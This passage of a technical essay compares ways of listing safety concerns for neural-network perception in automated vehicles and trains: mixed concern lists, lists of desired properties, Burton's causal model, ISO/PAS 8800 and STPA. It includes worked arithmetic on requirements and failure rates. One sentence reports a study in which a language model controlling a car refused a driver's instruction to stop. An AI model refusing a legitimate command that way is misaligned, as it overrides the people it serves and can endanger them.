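For the data entries, the life-cycle stage partly separates causes from consequences, because people attach wrong labels before training begins and the consequences show up later. It doesn't do this within the modelling stage, which contains the four identical entries, or for entries that span several stages. Although the tags were never meant to explain failures, they work well for showing a team when to act on an entry, what sort of method to use and whom to work with.

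### Four hours on a power grid

Schnitzer and colleagues demonstrated the framework on an industrial project outside transport. When a power line touches something that conducts poorly, such as a tree, the leaking current can be too small for ordinary protection to detect but still start a wildfire. The project's neural network classifies voltage and current measurements by whether they contain such a fault. If it detects one, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

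The researchers simulated the process on this network instead of running it in full. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours, and they illustrate the results with four of the 24 hazards.

They ruled out discriminative data bias at once because the data consist only of voltages and currents. For lack of robustness, they judged an attack extremely unlikely but noisy measurements realistic. The team would therefore create perturbed data, mostly by simulation, and set a maximum tolerable drop in performance. They then assumed that the drop exceeded this limit, in which case the team would retrain the network on augmented data and check that accuracy on ordinary data had not fallen. For transparency towards users, they proposed a dashboard that shows the input behind each alarm. For data drift, they proposed retraining for new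 locations and regularly comparing the training data with data from operation.

The drift example also shows that overlap can be harmless. A grid in another climate is closer to what Bosch calls domain mismatch than to a change over time, but the team would retrain on local data whichever name it used.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that the case showed the framework to be effective. This is too strong, because they report neither a value for the tolerable drop nor a measurement of the network before or after treatment. They had also compiled the list around this project's requirements, so it was likely to fit. The interviews do show that people who know a system can work through such entries quickly, make sensible plans, and drop an irrelevant entry with a reason that an auditor can check.

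### Counting, ranking and signing off

Overlap between entries is defensible when a team is dealing with a single failure. If a detector misses a pedestrian at night and the team files the miss under both brittleness and domain mismatch, a measure that makes the detector find the pedestrian helps with both entries. Overlap becomes a problem when people treat each entry as a unit.

Suppose that a team records 100 missed pedestrians in testing. It files 60 under brittleness (B) and 70 under domain mismatch (D), so 30 must be under both:

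|B ∪ D| = |B| + |D| − |B ∩ D| = 60 + 70 − 30 = 100

The team now retrains the network on augmented images, which fixes the 30 misses in the overlap and no others. Both entries have improved, as Abrecht and colleagues would expect. But anyone who adds up the entries will count 60 repairs out of 130 problems, or 46%, when the team has fixed 30 out of 100. The overlap is harmless for the misses inside it. However, if the team signs off both entries because each now has a mitigation that demonstrably works, the sign-off also covers the 70 misses outside the overlap, which remain.

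Ranking also depends on how finely the entries are divided, even when they don't overlap. Before the retraining, domain mismatch has more misses than brittleness and comes first. If someone splits it into "different camera" and "different region", with 35 misses each, brittleness moves to the top although the network has not changed. Bosch made a similar split when it turned one entry about the data distribution in 2020 into four in 2024. The split was reasonable, since the four parts call for different work, but a team that ranks its priorities by entry size would have changed them for no good reason.

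Overlap can also make a safety argument look broader than it is. Willers and colleagues match nine concerns with ten mitigations in a table of 24 pairings. One mitigation, getting the network to output reliable confidence information, is listed for five of the nine concerns, so if it fails, all five lose a mitigation. One of the five is distributional shift over time, and its only other mitigation in the table is continuous learning and updating. Confidence information is least dependable under shift, where Beemelmanns and colleagues found that corrections tuned on familiar data fail.

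None of this refutes the Bosch position. Abrecht and colleagues neither count nor rank their concerns, and they ask developers of mitigations to state which concerns a measure addresses and to what extent. A team can avoid the arithmetic errors above by recording that extent instead of a tick, and by filing each failure once with as many labels as apply.

However, signing off entries one by one is a normal use of these lists. In *AI Hazard Management*, the team repeats assessment and treatment until every hazard meets its acceptance criteria or the team concludes that this is impossible. The process allows for some interaction between entries. If making a network more robust lowers its overall accuracy, the team has to reassess the accuracy too. But the process has no comparable step for when the evidence for one entry depends on another.

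Such a dependence could arise in safe.trAIn, a German research project on a driverless regional train. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) describes how the project worked through a slightly modified Siemens list of 22 concerns for a network that detects obstacles on the track. It names suitable methods or documented processes for 17 entries, including lack of robustness. It sets concept drift aside as irrelevant because obstacles such as people will hardly change during the life of a train. The project could not demonstrate mitigation for the remaining four entries: synthetic data, corner cases, uncertainty and data drift.

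Robustness and synthetic data are separate entries, but the evidence for robustness may depend on synthetic data. For the track detector in the same project, Schnitzer and colleagues proposed in 2024 to test robustness on real images altered to imitate bad light and other conditions, because real recordings of every condition are scarce. They noted that engineers must then justify that the altered images reflect real ones, which is also the problem with synthetic data. If the robustness evidence for the obstacle detector is of this kind, the robustness entry looks closed but depends on the synthetic data entry, which is still open. Similarly, a rare kind of fog could fall under both robustness, which has a method, and corner cases, which the project left open.

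### Do practitioners find the lists useful?

The best evidence for mixed lists is that engineers keep using them. The German "Safe AI for Automated Driving" project had 24 partners and a budget of €41 million. According to Hüger, it merged three published lists of concerns into one and developed and evaluated about 80 methods. It also paired each developer of a method with a "safety buddy" and a "test buddy", the kind of cooperation across specialisms that the Bosch engineers hope for. One concern on the merged list was unreliable confidence. One method for addressing it was Monte Carlo dropout, in which engineers run many random variations of a network on the same image and measure how much the answers differ.

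This adoption was not independent of the people who wrote the lists, though. The same project partly funded Willers and colleagues' work, and Hüger co-wrote another of the three lists. Schnitzer is an author of both the Siemens list and the report on the train. Many of the 80 methods would probably exist without any list, since machine learning researchers were already working on robustness and calibration for their own reasons.

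Abrecht and colleagues report that feedback from engineers led to their revisions, but they don't report how many engineers responded or what those engineers had tried to do with the earlier list. They also cite interview studies in which engineers asked for better collaboration, better tools and a clearer understanding of what machine learning can and cannot do. The interviews establish a need, but another kind of list might meet it equally well. None of these works compares teams that used a mixed list with teams that used a different list or none.

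The train project is more specific evidence in the lists' favour. It had not worked on uncertainty, and Zeller and Schnitzer say so in print because the list had an entry for uncertainty.

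## The case for listing desired properties

A list can also start from the qualities that a network should have. Each entry then records that one of these qualities may be missing, whatever the cause. In *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020) proposed five such entries for highly automated driving (HAD) and called them "DNN insufficiencies", which means nearly the same as ISO's term "functional insufficiencies".

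| What is lacking | Where engineers notice it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Input from a different distribution than the training data | A network trained on European cities is less accurate in Asian ones |
| Robustness | Disturbed input | Dust, raindrops or a squashed insect on the lens; an attacker's sticker |
| Explainability | Inner workings | Nobody can establish which features led to a detection |
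| Plausibility | Output | A pedestrian of a physically impossible size; high confidence in a wrong answer |
| Efficiency | Demands on the hardware | Computing takes too long or needs too much memory |

Sämann and colleagues claim that the five cover DNN insufficiencies comprehensively. They seem to reason that an examiner can look only at a network's input, inner workings, output and hardware, and that at least one item on the list addresses each.

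Some of the five properties are much easier to measure than others. Engineers can measure generalisation and robustness by altering the test images and recalculating the usual accuracy scores. They can measure efficiency by recording running time, number of operations and memory use. Sämann and colleagues named no comparable score for explainability or plausibility. They hoped for "safety metrics" based on heat maps (pictures of which image areas mattered to the network) and other views of the network's internals, but in 2020 they described this research as barely begun.

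### Four insufficiencies and three goals

Later that year Sämann and six co-authors from the car industry and a university drew up a shorter list. The two approaches share a contributor, as Raafatnia, one of the six, also worked on both Bosch lists. Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues (2020), in *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, name four insufficiencies: black-box nature, simple performance issues, incorrect internal logic and instability.

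A simple performance issue is a poor result on images whose content is close to the training data. For example, if few training images show rain, the network may do badly in rain. Incorrect internal logic means the network has learned a wrong rule, such as predicting a pedestrian below every traffic light. Instability means a slight disturbance can change the output drastically. These three concerns roughly cover what Sämann and colleagues call generalisation and robustness, and "black-box nature" corresponds to a lack of what they call explainability. The shorter list deliberately leaves out efficiency. Plausibility reappears in it as a mitigation that checks the network's output while the car is driving, because pedestrians cannot vanish in plain view.

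Schwalbe and colleagues turn three of the four insufficiencies into goals for a pedestrian detector. The detector should perform safely on a set of inputs that covers all relevant cases, including each safety-critical subset, such as children or partly hidden people. It should follow the logic that people assume it follows when they generalise from test images. It should also be stable under small, relevant disturbances.

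The goal about logic looks the hardest to test, but *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance* (Schwalbe, 2022) develops methods for testing it. They attach a small linear model to one of the network's layers and train it on a few labelled examples to recognise a concept such as "eye". Engineers can then check whether the network is consistent with a rule such as "eyes usually belong to an obstacle". In experiments on object detectors, these checks uncovered a substantial number of errors.

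### From "robust" to a requirement

The main advantage of listing desired properties is that engineers can define a metric, a threshold and a test for each property without first working out why networks lack it. A car maker can put the requirement into a contract with a supplier who keeps the training data secret, and can reject a network that fails the test without knowing whether the data or the architecture caused the failure.

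For a car whose emergency brake depends on a pedestrian detector, the requirement "The detector shall be robust" is not yet testable, because it doesn't specify which pedestrians the detector must detect, under which disturbances, or how many it may miss.

The car's braking distance helps to settle which pedestrians count. *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a dataset for detecting road users, reads US regulations as requiring a car at 100 km/h to detect pedestrians at least 50 metres away. In a simple model of a camera, a person of height H at distance Z has a height in the image of

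h = f · H / Z

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For one of the dataset's two sensors, a child about one metre tall gives a threshold of 16.5 pixels. The requirement could therefore apply to every unobstructed pedestrian at least that tall in the image.

Fifty metres is a short stopping distance, though. A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres per second, so stopping within 50 metres takes a steady deceleration of 27.8² / (2 · 50) ≈ 7.7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If detection and the brakes together take half a second to respond, the car has only 36 metres left and needs 10.7 m/s², more than most road tyres can deliver. A careful team would choose a longer distance, even though the child would appear smaller in the image.

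The team then chooses the disturbances. Schwalbe and colleagues mention fog, dust, faulty pixels, transmission errors and attacks. Suppose the team starts with image noise up to the highest level that the camera's specification allows. It adds this noise to its test images and counts the pedestrians that the detector finds in the clean image but misses in the noisy one:

q = (found when clean, missed when noisy) / (found when clean)

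Comparing the same pedestrians in the clean and noisy images separates robustness from ordinary accuracy, but it also lets a poor detector pass. A detector that finds only one pedestrian in a thousand, and finds that one again in the noisy image, has q = 0. The team therefore also needs a requirement for accuracy on clean images.

Finally, the team sets a threshold, say 1%, and works out how many pedestrians it has to test. If the true value of q is 1% or more, the probability of no losses among n independently chosen pedestrians is at most 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 pedestrians without a loss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that q is below 1%. To allow one loss, the team needs 473 pedestrians. Frames from one video aren't independent, because they show the same pedestrian.

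The finished requirement might read: "In images with noise up to the camera's specified maximum, the detector shall miss fewer than 1% of the unobstructed pedestrians at least 16.5 pixels tall that it finds in the clean versions of those images, with 95% confidence." An outside tester could check this without seeing the training data.

None of these steps used a theory of why networks fail, but they required knowledge of brakes, cameras and noise. The choice of disturbances is the weakest step, because a detector can pass the noise test and still fail on a dirty lens. Schwalbe and colleagues admit that identifying all realistic disturbances remains a challenge.

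The task is easier for a simple sensor, because a voltage reading can go wrong in far fewer ways than a camera image. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) tested the robustness of a learned model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge. They fed it disturbed sensor readings and took the kinds of failure from ISO 26262's table for sensors: out-of-range values, constant offsets, stuck signals and oscillations.

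The 1% is also only an assumption. It should be calculated from the number of accidents that society will accept, how often pedestrians appear, and how often another sensor makes up for a miss. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that someone has already broken down the risk limit for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper adds that no such breakdown is available for level 3 automation, in which cars drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over.

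### Properties in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, treats properties as one of several sources of safety requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) lists what a team should derive these requirements from: the functional requirements, the safety requirements that the wider system places on the AI, a definition of the possible inputs, "AI safety properties", safety analyses, and functional insufficiencies found in operation. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) write that the properties of the model itself include robustness, generalisation, reliability, predictability, bias and fairness. They consider this list too broad for perception and use Sämann's five instead.

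Abbaspour and colleagues, who work at the chip maker Qualcomm, show the derivation for a module that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The danger is that the module mistakes an ordinary road beside a motorway for the motorway itself and offers to take over the steering. They derive the requirements in parallel from different inputs:

- From *robustness*, they require that accuracy fall by less than 1% under satellite positioning errors of up to 5 metres, noisy camera images, and light to moderate rain or fog.
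- From *reliability*, they require at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours.
- From *fairness*, they require that accuracy differ by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, or between wet and dry roads.
- From a *safety analysis* of what happens if the car leaves its permitted roads unnoticed, they require it to alert the driver and slow down if the module's confidence drops below 0.80.
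- From *functional insufficiencies*, they require a check every ten minutes that recalibrates the sensors, or switches to others, if the positioning error exceeds 10 metres.

The example shows that a property can easily be turned into a number, but that the number may mean little. Abbaspour and colleagues set a rate of five classifications per second for the confidence score. At that rate, the module makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99% would permit 1,800 errors, while the other half of the same requirement permits one. The two halves could agree only if a long run of wrong outputs counted as a single error. Even one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres at 100 km/h. They mention a possible target of one undesired event per million kilometres, so the rest of the system would have to catch 999 errors out of 1,000. They call the example a proof of concept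 and propose tightening the thresholds until the measured risk meets the target. That procedure is sensible, but it makes the first numbers little more than a starting guess.

Requirements that come from different inputs also leave a gap. The robustness requirement covers positioning errors of up to 5 metres, and the ten-minute check responds above 10 metres. Another requirement makes the car slow down if the position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds. A slow drift to 7 metres would fall outside all three. The low-confidence rule might catch it, but only if the module detects a problem. The property and the insufficiency both concern positioning errors, and a team that had traced them to this common cause would probably have seen the gap.

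ISO uses its causal model of functional insufficiencies, which includes a cause-and-effect chain and classes of root causes, to derive safety requirements and measures that reduce risk. It describes the properties separately, as material for a convincing claim that the system is safe, with details in a non-binding two-page annex. Both properties and causes lead to requirements, but in different ways.

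A team that starts from desired properties can look for causes when a test fails. Skoglund and colleagues describe a process in which engineers estimate the risk of the failure, look for its root cause in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design, and then change whichever was at fault. On this view, the team doesn't need to know the causes of poor robustness in advance. This is a good defence of starting from properties, provided that tests find failures before drivers encounter them.

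ISO leaves much of the work to each project, because AI changes quickly and its uses differ. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) criticises the ISO document for specifying what engineers must achieve but not how they can quantify and verify it. ISO is revising the document, but abandoned a proposal for a second part in March 2026.

Some properties are hard to quantify. ISO/PAS 8800 includes "value alignment", defined as behaviour aligned with human values and with what people expect the system to do. Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) examined this property in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, for language models that turn a driver's spoken commands into control of the car. They class three of the five methods they take from ISO/PAS 8800 as qualitative, including the use of an ethical framework. They then gave 30 spoken commands to each of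 four models, and one model refused an instruction to stop. Such refusals are easy to count, but the count covers only a small part of alignment with human values.

A more general document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, has a similar list. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published it in 2024 as guidance for all industries, under the title *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, and ISO/PAS 8800 adapts its framework of safety properties to cars. For camera perception, Pavlitska and colleagues count six properties in TR 5469: specifiability, generalisation, domain shift, robustness, diversity and confidence. Domain shift is out of place because it is not a quality of the network, so a list of properties can evidently become as mixed as a list of concerns.

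### Missing properties and their sources

Abrecht and colleagues define a safety concern as a source of a functional insufficiency. This definition implies an objection to property lists. "Lack of robustness" describes a network's errors on disturbed images without identifying whether the data, the loss or the architecture caused them, which a team needs to know to repair the network.

Sämann and colleagues discuss causes but keep them off the list. They divide the reasons for insufficiencies into "inherited" ones, which lie in the principles of the technology, and "acquired" ones, which lie in how developers specify the ODD and the data, design the network, train it and process its output. Both kinds of reason produce insufficiencies, insufficiencies produce errors, and some errors make the whole car fail. The framework is tidier than the Bosch lists because it separates causes from missing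 properties. Its weakness is that it doesn't link particular reasons to particular insufficiencies, so an engineer whose detector fails the noise test can't use it to tell where in development the fault lies. Sämann and colleagues also leave it to future work to establish which safety mechanisms reduce which insufficiencies.

Knowing the cause of a safety concern sometimes doesn't help engineers much. Pavlitska and colleagues note that vulnerability to attacks may come from the way networks divide a high-dimensional space, and not simply from poor training. If so, developers can't remove the cause while still using these networks. They can still measure how often attacks succeed, set a limit on that rate, and add a second sensor if the network exceeds it.

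Defenders of property lists also reply that the Bosch lists include missing properties too. "Brittleness" is a lack of robustness, and "incomprehensibility" is a lack of explainability. Abrecht and colleagues attribute the failure at the stop sign to brittleness, while Sämann and colleagues list stickers of the same kind under lack of robustness. "Brittleness" therefore identifies the source of a failure no better than "lack of robustness" does.

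This reply is correct about those two entries, but most of the 2024 Bosch list consists of entries such as poor labels and insufficient coverage, which point to something developers can change. The two exceptions are a reason to reconsider those entries, but hardly a reason to stop listing sources. Gauerhof, in a dissertation on machine learning in safety-critical systems, asks that a safety case demonstrate both that a function has certain properties and that engineers have dealt with the causes of failure.

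### Safety and the evidence for it

Another objection is that properties on the same list don't all matter to safety in the same way. Schwalbe and colleagues accept this, writing that generalisation problems can directly cause hazardous failures, while the black-box property harms the safety case indirectly. So none of their three goals requires the network to be explainable.

Explainability still affects how engineers can test the goals. Formal verification proves mathematically that a network behaves correctly for a whole range of inputs. Engineers first have to express the requirement as limits on the values of the network's neurons, and Schwalbe and colleagues say this is seldom possible because nobody knows what most of the values mean. More explainability would therefore let engineers obtain stronger evidence.

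Efficiency affects safety both directly and indirectly. Running time has a direct effect because, at 100 km/h, an extra 0.1 seconds of computing moves the car 2.8 metres closer to the pedestrian before it brakes. The number of parameters matters indirectly because, as Sämann and colleagues point out, the hardware in a car is limited, and a large network may leave no room for a backup network.

A property list can accommodate this objection by following Schwalbe and colleagues in separating properties that affect what the car does from properties that affect what engineers can show. Users of Sämann's list don't always separate the two. Pavlitska and colleagues write that a lack of explainability is "not directly hazardous", yet their table of hazards gives it its own row, next to the row for collisions with undetected objects. The hazard in that row is that engineers cannot validate or debug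 the model, which hides its failure modes. The hidden failures would have to come from something else, such as poor generalisation or a lack of robustness, and both already have rows.

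## The case for separating causal levels

A table like the one by Pavlitska and colleagues could avoid such double counting by giving each kind of entry its own column. An engineer could then trace a missed pedestrian along a row to the weakness that produced it, and then to the gap in the training data. Burton worked out such a scheme in 2022.

### Burton's causal model

Burton adapts the chain of fault, error and failure described by Avižienis and colleagues to a trained network followed by a post-processing step. Post-processing may suppress the output for images unlike the training data, repeat a calculation by other means, or check whether an output is plausible. Burton's "ML system" (machine learning system) includes the network, the data and design choices behind it, and the post-processing.

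His model has four links:

- A *cause* is a limitation in the training data or the architecture. His examples include distributional shift, insufficient knowledge of the possible inputs, and a lack of "scalable oversight", which means that people can check only a small share of what the system does.
- An *insufficiency* is the resulting weakness of the trained network.
- An *error* is a wrong output, which occurs when a triggering input uncovers the insufficiency.
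- A *failure* occurs when post-processing doesn't compensate for the error well enough, so that the ML system can act unsafely.

Suppose the training images contain few people under umbrellas, and the network learns to rely on the outline of a head to detect people. When somebody with an umbrella steps into the road, the network outputs no bounding box. If post-processing compares the image with radar data, it may detect a solid object that the network missed. Otherwise the planning software receives data showing an empty road.

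Burton calls lack of explainability an exacerbating factor, meaning something that makes safety measures less effective. It is not a link in this chain, but it limits both post-processing and the causal analysis itself. A shortage of the training data needed to correct a bias is another such factor.

Separating causal levels also lets an analyst keep "incomprehensibility", which fits the 2024 Bosch definition badly, without claiming that it produces wrong outputs. "Brittleness" and "lack of robustness" no longer have to be treated as competing entries, because both are names for an insufficiency.

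Engineers can work through the model in either direction. They can start from a type of insufficiency and ask what it could lead to, or start from a failure found in testing and look for its causes. Burton recommends doing both.

### The table for pedestrian detection

Burton's example is a function that has to detect every pedestrian within a critical range, in any sequence of N images, accurately enough to avoid a collision. His table of errors and countermeasures contains these four rows, among others:

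| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Design-time measure (metric) | Operation-time measure (metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of robustness | How networks react to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to attacks and disturbances) | Robustness certificates (strength of disturbance they cover) |
| Missed pedestrian | Lack of generalisation | Underspecification; lack of scalable oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD) | Comparison with sensor data (share of errors caught) |
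| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling, which rescales the scores (remaining error and accuracy rates) | None |
| False alarm | Lack of generalisation | Distributional shift | None | Detection of unfamiliar inputs (share of errors caught) |

Distributional shift is a cause here, while lack of robustness and unreliable confidence are insufficiencies. Lack of explainability has no row.

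The benefit of separating causal levels is clearest for generalisation. A list of missing properties would have one entry for poor generalisation, but the table separates cases caused by underspecification from cases caused by shift. The team can address underspecification before release by balancing the training set. The table lists no design-time measure for shift, so the team has to rely on detecting unfamiliar inputs on the road.

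The rows on robustness and confidence are weaker because the causes they list nearly repeat the problems. Saying that a network lacks robustness because of how it reacts to minor changes explains little, and neither does attributing "unreliable confidence" to "uncalibrated scores". Separate columns make this repetition easy to spot because they put the two phrases side by side, whereas a mixed list can include "brittleness" for years without anyone asking what causes it. However, a hurried team may assume that a cause has been found just because the cell is filled in.

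The table also lists distribution shift only beside false alarms, which is odd. A new kind of vehicle could just as well lead to a missed object, which is usually worse. The table is an excerpt from a longer analysis, so the gap may just reflect which entries were chosen.

### From property tests to a failure rate

The columns also matter for the argument that a system is safe enough. Burton writes A(i) for the condition that an input i meets the stated assumptions, for example that it comes from inside the ODD. G stands for the guarantee that the output has to satisfy, and M_S for the ML system. The measured failure rate is the share of valid inputs for which the guarantee doesn't hold:

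λ = #{i : A(i) and not G(i, M_S(i))} / #{i : A(i)}

The system is acceptable if 1 − λ ≥ AC, where AC is the lowest tolerable rate of success. Counting failures directly is seldom enough, because a very low target needs a very precise estimate and failures cluster in inputs that the tests may not contain. Burton therefore adds evidence about separate properties of the trained network M_M. For each property k, from 1 to n, two conditions have to hold:

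E_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ VT_k and OT_k(S_k, M_M) ≥ DC_k

E_k is the result of testing the property on a set of inputs S_k, and VT_k is the target for that test. OT_k is the share of the related insufficiencies or errors that operation-time measures detect, and DC_k is the share they must detect. If all 2n conditions hold, the team infers that 1 − λ ≥ AC, though this is an inductive inference, not a proof. Burton calls the remaining gap a "leap of faith" and wants evidence that makes it as small as possible.

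A little arithmetic explains why each property has to be tied to a failure. Let e_k be the share of inputs on which the network makes a dangerous error of class k, and d_k the share of those errors that the operation-time measures stop. If every dangerous error belongs to some class, then

λ ≤ Σ_k e_k (1 − d_k)

Suppose disturbed images lead to dangerous errors on 0.2% of inputs and the car stops 90% of these errors, while unfamiliar pedestrians lead to errors on 0.1% and the car stops half. The bound is 0.02% + 0.05% = 0.07%, which meets a limit of 0.1%. Suppose the team also reports that experts found the network's heat maps sensible for 95% of images. This changes none of the rates above, so the bound stays at 0.07%. The heat maps would affect the bound only if the team could show that sensible ones go with fewer missed pedestrians. Burton therefore asks for an argument that each property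 correlates with the remaining failures, and says that measures of explainability may only raise confidence in other evidence.

Standards have moved some way in this direction. Burton proposed that ISO/PAS 8800, then in preparation, should refer to a causal model, and the published version includes one, along with a classification of errors by their effect on safety. According to Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, the published document requires a refined safety requirement to trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a vehicle safety requirement or a critical scenario, or to the root causes and triggering conditions of functional insufficiencies.

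### How many missed frames make a collision

Burton's λ counts inputs, although his criterion for pedestrians refers to sequences of images. Czarnecki and Kuwajima focus on sequences. They define a hazardous error pattern by the size and timing of errors, and work out which patterns a given car can tolerate.

In the main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stopped vehicle, brakes gently for 15 seconds and stops five metres short. Interruptions to the braking that total less than 1.97 seconds cannot cause a collision, however they are spread out. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, an impact in the most severe injury class becomes possible. One long interruption is worse than several short ones, since a single interruption of 2.39 seconds can lead to the same impact speed as two that total four seconds.

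Czarnecki and Kuwajima then work backwards through the software. The car stops braking when the tracker, which follows objects from frame to frame, loses the vehicle. This happens only after a run of missed detections, because the tracker keeps following an object for a while without new ones. In the driving software they tested, it did so for nine frames, and they calculated that up to 16 missed frames would be safe. They checked this by deleting detections in a realistic simulator, with 100 runs for each number of frames. The car never crashed with 23 consecutive misses, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27.

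The undisturbed car stops within 56 frames, so the proposed requirement limits the probability of 24 or more misses in any 56 frames. This is very different from limiting the share of missed frames. If a detector misses 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the probability of at least 24 misses in 56 frames is about two in ten billion. If it instead recognises nine out of ten stopped vehicles in every frame and never recognises the tenth, perhaps an oddly shaped trailer, it still misses 10% of frames, but the probability is one in ten.

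The same problem affects one of Hawkins's sample requirements, that a network detect stop signs in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. Hawkins derives the figure from how many detections per sign the car needs. But if a tester averages over all signs, a network could pass while missing one sign in twenty in every frame. The error column should therefore contain a pattern such as "missed in 24 of 56 frames", because "missed stop sign" is too coarse.

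Scene conditions need sorting as well. Czarnecki and Kuwajima ask whether a condition reaches the sensors and whether it affects the step from bad driving to harm:

| | Affects whether the behaviour does harm | Doesn't affect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reaches the camera** | A stopped vehicle ahead | The vehicle's colour |
| **Doesn't reach it** | Road friction | Nothing the analysis needs |

Only conditions in the upper row can trigger an error, and even there the colour may not have contributed to a particular miss. A team needs the left column to estimate how bad a failure to brake would be, and can ignore the colour. The colour matters when the team asks why the detector missed the vehicle. An entry such as "bad weather" mixes these roles, because rain both blurs the image and lengthens the braking distance.

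### Every level is relative

A missed stop sign is a failure of the network but a faulty input to the braking software, so one might object that what belongs in a column headed "cause" depends on which component is being examined. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) gives a typical example in a fault tree (a diagram that traces a failure back to the events behind it) for an emergency braking system. One component can malfunction because of an error in its own decision logic or because its input is wrong. If the input is wrong, the search for the cause starts again one component upstream.

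Whether an event is a cause or a symptom depends on the component being analyzed. Once a team fixes the component, each event has one place in that component's table. The detector's error appears in the tracker's table as a faulty input, which links the two tables. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's backward analysis follows such links from the brakes to the detector.

The method works because people can read what the components pass to each other, such as a distance in metres. Czarnecki and Kuwajima concede that it doesn't apply to driving systems consisting mainly of neural networks, whose parts exchange values that people can't interpret. Nobody can specify which of those values count as errors. A team could still treat the whole system, from camera to brakes, as one component, but the table would then lack the intermediate steps that make it useful.

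Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025) pose a more radical challenge in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*. They represent perception as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of probabilities given its direct causes. A conventional fault tree of the same system had nodes for active insufficiencies, which Gansch and colleagues removed because they considered them aids to calculation and not real causal elements. In the new graph, arrows run directly from the scene to the sensor's misses, so Burton's second column seems to have disappeared.

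The insufficiency has arguably moved into the graph's probability tables. In the example, one sensor misses a small, largely hidden object 4.95% of the time and a normal-sized, unobstructed one 0.5% of the time. Another network would have different miss rates for the same scenes, and those rates describe its insufficiencies. This fits the earlier account of brittleness as a disposition. The graph is a good reason not to treat an insufficiency as one more event in a causal chain, but the table of safety concerns can still keep its column for insufficiencies.

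### Causes that run in circles

If a network is opaque, label errors may go unnoticed. These errors may make the next version brittle, and a brittle network is even harder to understand. A table that runs from left to right seems unable to show this loop.

Dates remove most of the difficulty. The labels of version 3 affect the network of version 3, and what the team learns from that network affects the labels of version 4. Let w_t be the share of wrong labels after t rounds of checking, and r the chance that a round finds and corrects any given one:

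w_{t+1} = (1 − r) w_t

With r = 0.5, an eighth of the original errors remain after three rounds. If opacity lowers r to 0.1, 73% remain. Opacity therefore makes a large difference unless w_0 is zero, in which case it makes none, as expected of an exacerbating factor. Burton's procedure is a cycle of this sort, in which the team repeats analysis, measures and tests until the argument is convincing.

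It is unclear whether this loop operates in practice. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people re-annotate four standard datasets. The number of labelled objects rose by 5% in Cityscapes and 60% in KITTI, two datasets of street scenes. Much of the KITTI increase came from objects that were small or in areas the original annotation rules had exempted. Among objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the annotators largely agreed, the missing labels came to 2.4% of the original number.

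Several annotators looked at each photograph again and found these objects without examining any network. So a lack of careful checking seems to have hidden the errors at least as much as opacity did. Penquitt and colleagues also found that detectors' scores depend heavily on label quality, while their ranking stays largely the same. But a score can change because the test labels changed, so this doesn't establish that bad labels make networks brittle.

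### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, rejects chains of events as a general model of accidents. She describes a system as controllers and processes connected by feedback, and an accident as a loss of control of the system, which can happen even when every component meets its specification. An investigator who follows a chain backwards tends to stop at the first thing that looks broken and may overlook how the components interact.

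Czarnecki and Kuwajima's experiment gives her some support. They calculated that 16 missed frames were safe, assuming that the car accelerates as hard as it can while the stopped vehicle is missing from its view. In the simulator, the car accelerated more gently, and 23 were safe. The danger of a run of misses therefore depends partly on what the planning software does when an object disappears from view. Someone who studied only a table of the detector's weaknesses would think of better training data and probably not of a more cautious planner. Burton considers measures outside the ML system, such as driving more slowly in certain weather, but he treats them as a reason to relax the requirements on that system.

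An analyst can combine the two approaches. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which ISO followed in an annex to its August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800. The analyst defines the purpose and scope, models the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and then identifies causal scenarios for them. Failing to brake for a pedestrian would be an unsafe control action. In one causal scenario, the detector misses the pedestrian, so the planner treats the road as empty. The analyst can then use Burton's columns to analyze the missed detection. The published document contains both an STPA example and its causal model.

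Leveson's criticism does count against reading each row as a complete account. In Gansch and colleagues' example, dense traffic affects one sensor by hiding objects from it and affects the other directly. The combined system is 9.6 times as likely to miss an object in dense traffic as in light traffic. The factor would be 1.2 if dense traffic acted only by hiding objects from the first sensor, and 8.1 if it acted only through the second. A graph can show this shared cause once, with two arrows, but a table has to repeat it in two rows, and a reader may not notice that the problems in both rows will occur together.

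### Links that nobody has measured

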